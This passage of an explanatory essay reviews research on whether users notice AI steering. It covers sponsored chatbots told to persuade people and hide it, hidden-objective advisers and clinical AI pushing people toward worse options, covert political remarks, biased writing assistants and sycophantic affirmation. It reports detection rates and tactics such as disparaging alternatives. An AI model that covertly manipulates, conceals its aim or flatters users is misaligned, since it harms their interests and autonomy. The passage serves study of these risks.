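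Trattner describes similar settings on other platforms. Meta's Instagram lets people adjust topics and reset their recommendations, though the system starts learning from their behaviour again after a reset. On Meta's Threads, people can address the algorithm in a public post. TikTok offers topic controls and keyword filters, but it states that the topic controls don't remove a subject completely.

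Written instructions let users make requests that few menus would offer. The clock enthusiast could ask for repair videos only at weekends, or for clips that don't stop just before the clock ticks. But she would be relying on a language model to interpret her request correctly and on the ranking system to apply it. Meta says it combines such instructions with its existing signals, so her viewing habits may still outweigh her request. People also write poor instructions, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries, although Facebook's follow-up questions might help.

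*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping a log of each user's written instructions. Users could edit old instructions, or press "up" or "down" beside one if the feed had reacted to it too little or too much. The log would show users that the system still had their instructions, but they would need other evidence to know that it was acting on those instructions.

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of Facebook's new controls, which are less than two months old. Official audits of older settings have varied in what they checked. European law requires large platforms to hire auditors, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares several of their reports. YouTube's auditors said they had compared recommendations before and after changing an option and found that it had an effect. For Facebook, the same firm reported checking that users could find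 and change the option, a check that a placebo control could pass. Its report on Instagram was almost identical.

Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what replaces it. Researchers could answer much of this with Kaplan and colleagues' method if it worked on Facebook. They could clone an account that watches clock videos, have one copy ask to see none until June, then have both copies watch the same few clock videos at midnight and compare their feeds. To learn how the setting makes people feel, they would need real users, including some whose written requests never reached the ranking system.

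## Can people tell when a chatbot is steering them?

Researchers can test a feed's settings by cloning an account and comparing the two feeds, but someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a novel sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The holiday reader never suspected that a publisher had paid for the praise that persuaded her. In recent experiments, most people in similar positions didn't report any steering either, though it sometimes changed their choices a great deal and sometimes hardly at all.

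### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* comes closest to the holiday reader's case. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive a copy. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who chose blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

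Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, which showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The first version put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third had the same instructions, but the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

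| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after learning which books were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
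| Persuading chatbot told to conceal it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People chose sponsored books only slightly more often with the neutral chatbot than with the search page, but nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them. The study used five models from different companies, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

The labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The researchers tested the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less secure than one within a single experiment.

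The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the others less appealing. They added caveats or warnings to non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The caveats and minimal descriptions were better predictors of people choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. But the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the study can't establish that these tactics caused the choices.

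Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare, which may help explain why so few people complained of bias. A reader who notices a chatbot's enthusiasm for one novel still doesn't know how attractive the other four would have sounded in a fair description.

### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of every book recommended to them and picked out the ones they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the percentage of their picks that were sponsored. Participants who said no scored zero.

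Suppose ten people use the chatbot, and eight notice nothing and score 0%. Another picks out a single sponsored book and scores 100%, and the tenth picks out one sponsored book and one ordinary book and scores 50%. The average is 15%, even though 20% of them noticed something. A low average can therefore mean that few people noticed any bias, or that those who did were wrong about which books it favoured.

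Only 22% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported bias, but on average 80% of their picks were correct. About 12% of search page users reported bias, and only 24% of their picks were correct, which is close to chance. Roughly one person in ten may report bias whatever the system does.

The 15% rate for the concealing chatbot was not significantly higher than the rate for the search page. But 68% of the picks those people made were correct, so many of them had probably noticed something real.

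The score doesn't penalise people for missing sponsored books, so someone who saw four and picked out only one would still score 100%. It also depends on what people mean by "bias". In the version that warned all participants and labelled the promoted books, only 40% reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias. The score of 35% therefore doesn't show that the other participants didn't know which books were sponsored.

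Tang and colleagues found something similar in a 2024 study of 179 people, which tested a chatbot that put personalised advertisements in its answers. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements, and even preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

### Standing by the choice

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Depending on the version, 30% to 39% kept it, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuading chatbots created "genuine conviction". Otherwise, they argue, the persuaded participants would have given up their books more readily than those who had chosen without persuasion.

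But most participants also seem not to have cared much which book they got. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book. In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2. It is probably easier to move someone between two books she would give up for a dollar than to talk her out of one she has been waiting months to read.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people change their minds. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuading versions, by three points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant one point with the search page. Most people had already taken the dollar, so a five-point drop was a larger fraction of those who had kept their book. With the unlabelled persuading chatbot, 26 people, about one in six of those who had kept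 their book, now gave it up, while five switched from the dollar to the book.

This is close to asking the holiday reader whether she would stand by her purchase after learning of the payment. Most people who had kept their books stood by them. Some who changed their minds may have been reacting to the news that the experiment was about manipulation, regardless of which book they had picked. That would explain why the fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. Also, people who had already taken the dollar could not use the exchange to show that they regretted their choice of book.

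Users' ratings gave little sign that anything was wrong. Those who used the persuading chatbot were slightly more satisfied than those who used the search page (4.16 against 4.00 on a five-point scale) and about equally confident that their book suited them. The survey also asked whether people felt in control of the shopping process, but the researchers don't report those answers separately. They apparently count towards the satisfaction score.

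### Advisers that favour the worse option

The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, but real sponsors' products may not be. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal one. An adviser may then have a reason to recommend something that is plainly worse for the user.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers of this kind on 233 people. Each person considered three imaginary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, then rated them again.

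One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best one. The third had a hidden objective and a set of established influence tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

The journal *PNAS* published the final version of the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two steering advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five to eight times. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

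Most people still called the steering advisers helpful:

| Adviser | Called helpful in financial decisions | Called helpful in emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

People can find an adviser helpful even when they notice it is steering them, just as a customer can find a car salesman helpful while knowing he earns a commission. Unprompted comments are more direct evidence of what people noticed. In the earlier version of the paper, Sabour and colleagues report that nobody who discussed a financial decision with the neutral adviser mentioned a possible ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the adviser had a hidden objective and 29% with the added tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 2.5%, 8% and 10%, and the differences were not significant.

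The tactics may therefore have made people more suspicious of the financial adviser without making it more effective. But there were only about 40 people in each group, so the difference between 13% and 29% is about six people. Unprompted comments also miss anyone who was suspicious but didn't say so, just as some people in the choice-blindness experiments noticed a swapped photograph and kept quiet.

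Users' ratings can even favour the chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those whose chatbot argued for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot argued against it. A company that looked only at such ratings could keep the chatbot that misleads users.

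### Whether expertise helps

People might be easy to steer because they know little about the subject. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 physicians from 42 countries, all experts in neurocritical care, who made decisions about anonymised cases in that field. Each physician used the same AI model under two conditions. The model had two sets of instructions, one to guide physicians towards correct decisions and one to steer them towards harmful ones.

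The harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the steering AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

About a quarter of the 190 noticed something odd, but hardly any of the physicians recognised it as steering. A doctor who thinks the software made a mistake may reject that answer and trust the next one, while a doctor who suspects it is working against her will probably stop using it. Physicians have good reason to expect errors from medical software, but much less reason to expect sabotage. These physicians might also have been more careful with real patients.

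Experts can also follow an AI's lead when it argues honestly. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analysed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. On each of several judgment calls, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

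More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers omitted a cause of their choices. Their decisions weren't necessarily bad, since both options were reasonable and they may have found the arguments convincing. But a colleague who read their explanations would not have learned that they might have recommended the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

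### Eight weeks of political asides

These studies each covered a single session or task, on subjects the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company quietly changed the instructions of a chatbot that people used every day. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had used it for four weeks.

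For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or automation, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences arguing against the user's view of the policy, at most once per conversation and only when the remark fitted naturally. The other participants used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with another chatbot that openly argued against their view.

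| Result | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall views on basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

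The covert effect on overall views was barely statistically significant, and the change of one percentage point was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page to give the chatbot more chances to raise the subject. By the end, 40% of the group had still heard nothing about basic income, and the subject had come up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

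To measure detection, Velez and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They then compared the ratings of people whose chatbot had secret instructions with the ratings of people whose chatbot had none. People who think every chatbot is biased should be equally common in both groups, so they shouldn't distort the comparison. But the comparison can't show which individuals noticed something or whether they knew what the chatbot was promoting.

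The increase in suspicion was small but statistically significant. People with the covert version were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although they had sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks. All participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

### Why shoppers moved more than voters

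Part of the difference may be that people don't much mind which book they read, since so many participants preferred a dollar. But firm political opinions can't explain much of the result on basic income. Velez and colleagues chose that topic because few Americans have settled views on it, and a single open conversation moved people from the same pool by 21 points. The covert effect also didn't vary with the strength of people's original views. Firm opinions would probably matter more for a subject such as abortion, where the researchers would expect an even smaller effect.

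Weak preferences also cannot explain all of the strong results, because the physicians had years of training in the decisions they were making and presumably cared about getting them right.

A second possibility is that people are easier to steer when nothing is at stake. This could have inflated Sabour and colleagues' results, since nobody had to live with the fitness tracker or the damaged friendship. It may also have inflated the physicians' results. The stakes in the book experiment were small but real, because participants believed they would receive the book.

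*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But the experiment tested fundraising, not hidden advice against the donor's interests, so it doesn't show that people would miss a bad recommendation when their own savings depended on it.

The chatbot's opportunity to raise the subject seems to explain more. Everyone in the book experiment asked for a book, which gave the chatbot an opening to promote one. Political openings were rare, even though basic income is related to everyday subjects such as work and money. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon argues more generally that it may be hard to turn an ability to persuade into influence outside experiments.

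The covert remarks were rare, but that doesn't fully explain why they had so little effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the remarks moved the views of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for such remarks received more than twice as many as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views moved no further.

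The remaining difference probably comes from the length of the argument and the timing of the survey. Users can easily ignore a couple of sentences about basic income in a chat about a household budget, but a whole conversation on the subject gives the chatbot time to answer their doubts, as the holiday reader's chatbot did when she asked whether the novel dragged. The researchers also surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income a month earlier. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point change would have lasted.

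An earlier test on the same platform supports the explanation about length. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version moved people's views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic income remarks, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A chatbot can therefore noticeably change people's views without telling them its aim if they are already discussing the subject with it.

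Chatbots have more opportunities for hidden steering in shopping than in politics, since people often ask them what to buy. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic which found that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. People who do ask give the chatbot the same kind of opportunity as someone who asks for a novel. With enough users, even a small effect could matter in a close election.

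### When hiding weakens the steering

Steering that is hard to notice can still have little effect. Hardly anyone identified the sponsored books at the top of the search page, but people chose those books only slightly more often than chance would predict. Steering can also work when it is disclosed. The labelled chatbot had the highest detection score of the five versions, and more than half of its users still chose a sponsored book. Some of them may have read the label and still been convinced by the chatbot's case for the book.

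A regulator who looked only at detection scores would therefore worry most about the search page, which barely influenced anyone. Looking only at sales of sponsored books would mean treating the labelled chatbot almost as harshly as the unlabelled one, although users of the labelled chatbot had a much better chance to take the sponsorship into account.

Hiding the chatbot's aim also makes it less effective for the company. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its aim, its detection score fell by about half, but the share of sponsored choices also fell by 20 percentage points. Under this instruction, the chatbot described the other books more fully and tied the sponsored one less often to the reader's tastes. These changes account statistically for most of the lost influence. Even so, people using this hard-to-detect chatbot chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance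 would predict.

In the political experiment, a company could have had more influence by raising basic income more often or arguing for longer, but either would have made the persuasion easier to notice. To test part of this trade-off, the researchers gave the same opening messages to a chatbot with the open instructions. They then scored both sets of replies with a program that predicts which answers people prefer, and the covert replies scored higher than the open ones in 67% of pairs. So a company that pushed harder might lose users even if those users never realized what the company wanted them to believe.

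Outsiders may be better able to detect covert steering than the people it targets. Velez and colleagues point out that any covert persuasion by a chatbot must appear somewhere in its answers, so auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. The holiday reader saw one warm description of a family saga, but an auditor who asked for a hundred holiday novels and found that the warmest descriptions were repeatedly of the same publisher's books would have much better grounds for suspicion.

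## Are views formed with an AI's help still the user's own?

Auditors can find out from a chatbot's answers whether it keeps praising one publisher's books, but not whether a user who has come to agree with it holds that view as her own. This is especially hard to judge when an AI helps a user write, because its words appear under her name.

Suppose a woman is emailing her council about a plan to close her street to cars. She supports the plan because her son cycles to school. When she pauses, her email program suggests a sentence saying that local shops would lose trade. She hadn't thought of that, but it sounds right, so she keeps it and adds two lines about the bakery on the corner. By the end of the email, she is asking the council to reconsider the plan.

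### Writing with a biased assistant

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment on this question by Maurice Jakesch. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to take that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view themselves.

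*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words favouring the tests and could accept them by pressing Tab. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help, and a control group had neither.

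On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. The list had a weaker effect, so reading the arguments can't fully explain the change. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too, even though one would expect them to be less sympathetic to testing than average.

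In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant shifted towards the AI's, while the control group's didn't. About three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others about it straight after they had written reduced the shift.

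Those who learned of the bias afterwards were in much the same position as the holiday reader who learns about the publisher's payment, and on average they kept their new views. That may have been reasonable, since an argument about the constitution is no worse because a biased program suggested it. But a writer should doubt whether she has heard the other side, and a warning about bias doesn't give her the arguments she missed.

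Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify why writing changed people's minds, and suggested three possibilities. People may have adjusted their opinions to avoid contradicting what they had just written, or treated their own essays as evidence of what they thought. Or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily when they answered the survey. On the first two explanations, the woman changes her mind about the street because she wrote the letter, much as people in choice-blindness experiments came to like options they wrongly believed they had chosen. On the third, she changes it because of the shops, which is a real reason, although she may be forgetting some on the other side. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so she might go back to supporting the plan the following week.

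### How a suggestion becomes the writer's idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the process more closely. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, showing each a replay of the session, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment.

The suggestions appeared after a writer paused for about two seconds, often while working out what to say next. One participant recalled, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than thinking of a point of their own. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted sentences about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a suggestion, people often reworded it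 or added an example from their own lives. Some who rejected a suggestion then argued against it, so it still influenced what they wrote about.

The records show a similar pattern. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays people wrote with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied a writer's odds of covering it by 3.97, and of covering it in their own words by 1.65. If a fifth of writers would otherwise have mentioned a topic, about half would mention it after seeing a suggestion, and 29% would do so in their own words. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so much time judging its suggestions.

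The odds probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who had begun to write about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about it. The comparison with people who wrote alone is more reliable, and it also found that the critical assistant's users wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation. But the researchers had deliberately made the assistant one-sided, and it interrupted people often. A more neutral assistant that interrupted less would probably have had less effect.

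Participants felt in full control because they could change or delete any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. The woman writing to her council may agree with every sentence in her letter, but her view of the plan depends on how she weighs the reasons for and against it, and the assistant gave her reasons for only one side. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

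### Preferring the AI's version

People may still prefer an AI's words after writing down their own thoughts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A chatbot then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

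Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time. In 63% of the 4,503 cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion, and in about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't simply saving effort.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI versions 23 points more informative. These versions also made the same writers seem about 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, as well as richer and better educated. In a later game with real money, readers entrusted an extra 1.56p of a 20p stake to people whose paragraphs came from an AI.

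Writers liked the idea of seeming clearer and better informed, but most did not want an AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second study, warning writers that AI tends to make them seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

It is hard to tell whether the AI helped these people express their opinions or replaced those opinions. Röttger and colleagues count any consistent difference between the two versions as a distortion, but a person's own paragraph may also misrepresent her. Someone who feels strongly about hospital waiting times may write so stiffly that she seems not to care. The AI raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for people whose own writing made them seem unusually unsure, and by less than 3 points for those who already seemed very confident. This could mean that it helped people who write badly,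 or that it made everyone sound alike.

The chatbot changed readers' impressions roughly half as much when it received a full paragraph, and could use the writer's own reasons, as when it received only a rating and had to come up with reasons itself. With only a rating, someone who had given a proposal 80 out of 100 might approve a paragraph that supported her conclusion with an argument she had never considered. Even in these cases, writers preferred the AI's paragraph more often than not.

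A user can make an AI's argument her own by thinking it through and finding it persuasive, as people do with arguments from newspaper columns. If she signs a paragraph the AI helped write, she also becomes responsible for what it claims. But readers may still mistake the paragraph for a sign of how she reasons or how strongly she feels.

The researchers reduced the AI's exaggeration by having it write several paragraphs, then using trained models to pick the one whose position seemed closest to the writer's. This cut the added extremity by just over half, but people then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also made writers seem less confident and less clear than the usual AI versions did. A company that trains its assistant on users' choices might therefore end up keeping the exaggeration.

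### Being told that one is right

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or affirm users beyond what the facts or good judgement support. Here the user starts with a view of her own. Suppose the clock enthusiast misses her sister's birthday dinner because she is busy with a repair, and asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. GPT-4o and some of the other models tested are no longer current. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but hasn't disappeared.

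In one of the study's three experiments, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. Its replies either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who received affirming replies rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

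The experiments had no neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as mild agreement, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people into apologising. It is also unknown who was at fault in the remembered quarrels. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that affirmation made people's judgment worse, because the researchers adapted them from posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

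Participants often called the affirming chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and affirmation had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. They also rated affirming answers as better and were more willing to return for similar advice. Some participants were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. They trusted the supposed human more, but the affirming replies affected their judgment of the conflict about equally in both cases.

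If a chatbot tells the clock enthusiast that she did nothing wrong and she believes it, the view is still her own by most accounts of autonomy. But she asked because she wasn't sure, and affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. She would become more certain without thinking any more about her sister's evening.

### Advice that aims to please

Recognising flattery would stop a user from becoming too certain, but it wouldn't give her the honest opinion she wanted. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model. In the model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects her interests. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she believes she is, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe.

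In a simplified example, a voter hopes that rent control works, and an AI with access to the evidence rates the policy out of ten. If the AI always adds two points to please her, she can subtract two and recover the accurate rating. But if it gives an eight whether the evidence supports a four, a six or an eight, she can't tell which is right, even if she knows its ratings are slanted to please her. In the model, sophisticated users correct for the predictable slant but still learn less, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts.

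Users who underestimate the AI's tendency to please them mistake the slant for information, so people with different politics come to disagree about facts as well. Better-informed users get more informative advice with less slant. The distortion matters most when someone's preferences and expectations differ, as with a voter who wants rent control to work but suspects it doesn't. If she already believed in the policy, exaggeration would presumably do less to please her.

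These results are about an imagined AI, so they don't show how much real chatbots slant political advice. But Cheng and colleagues found that affirming answers got higher ratings, which suggests why a company might end up with a chatbot that behaves this way.

### Handing over judgment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that chatbots were weakening people's judgment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

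Conversations seldom reveal what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether an exchange could lead to one of these results. A Claude model graded each type of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message she had sent. The last two rows of the table come from a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

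| | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgments | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of severe potential | The AI confirms a delusion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |
| Conversations with severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Conversations with signs that it happened | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
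| Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Ratings where it seemed to have happened | Above average | Below average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

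Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then told it things like "it wasn't me", a fairly direct statement that the words were not their own. Regret alone is weaker evidence, because someone can regret a message that expressed exactly what they felt, for instance if it ended a relationship. Most of those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, which would explain why they still rated the conversations highly. However, a false belief can be a person's own, as when she thinks carefully about a rumour and wrongly accepts it.

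The study covers only one company's chatbot. It also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a user asked a friend before acting on Claude's advice. The model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect a change in Claude or its users, or only in who chose to leave ratings.

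Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do, or told it to write something for them, and usually accepted the result.

### Relying on advice one has reason to trust

Asking an adviser what to do can be an autonomous choice. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and that it is often appropriate for patients to treat doctors as authorities. They also say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS hasn't lost any power that matters in their sense, since she can still go where she wants.

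*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which people can reasonably treat as an authority on sums because they understand well enough what it can and can't do. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Hauswald's argument that AI can also function as an authority, since people's relationship to it resembles their relationship to human experts. But it also cites experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed an AI's recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with its reasoning.

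Some philosophers think that an expert's judgment should replace a person's own reasoning, a view called preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that such deference is especially risky with AI because it is opaque and gives little sign when it is wrong. The paper recommends weighing the AI's answer alongside one's other evidence. The woman writing to her council could do that by asking the baker whether closing the street would hurt trade, and she could drop the sentence if the baker expected more customers on foot.

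The clock enthusiast can reasonably rely on a chatbot to tell her which old dials might contain radium if its past answers on such matters have been accurate. A record of accuracy is harder to establish on questions like whether she owes her sister an apology. The chatbot's reassurance is worth something only if it would have told her to apologise had she behaved badly. She could get some idea of this by starting a new conversation, describing the missed dinner as her sister would, and seeing whether the chatbot now takes her sister's side.

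## How could one test whether a choice was really the user's?

The clock enthusiast can test a chatbot's reassurance by retelling the missed dinner from her sister's side. Researchers use or propose similar checks on choices, in which they change the user's instruction, the system's objective or what the user knows, and see whether the choice changes too. These checks can catch things that a questionnaire about feeling in control would miss, though each check also misses some things.

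### Does the user's instruction change the result?

The simplest check is to give a system two different instructions and compare the results, as the TikTok audit did with cloned accounts. This would show whether a user control is a placebo that has no effect on the results.

But a system can follow a user's choice and still have caused the user to want it. The chatbot would have given the holiday reader any novel she picked, so it would pass the test even though a publisher had paid for it to praise the one she chose.

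A system can also fail the check even when it did what its user wanted. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

### Would a different objective have led to a different choice?

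Researchers can also keep the user's request the same and change what the system is trying to achieve. In the book experiment, about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, but 61.2% did with the persuading chatbot. If the steering drove nobody away from a sponsored book, the share of sponsored picks it caused is:

(61.2 − 20) / 61.2 ≈ 0.67

Of every 100 people, about 61 took a sponsored book, and about 41 of those would otherwise have taken a different one. The answer depends on what the persuading chatbot is compared with:

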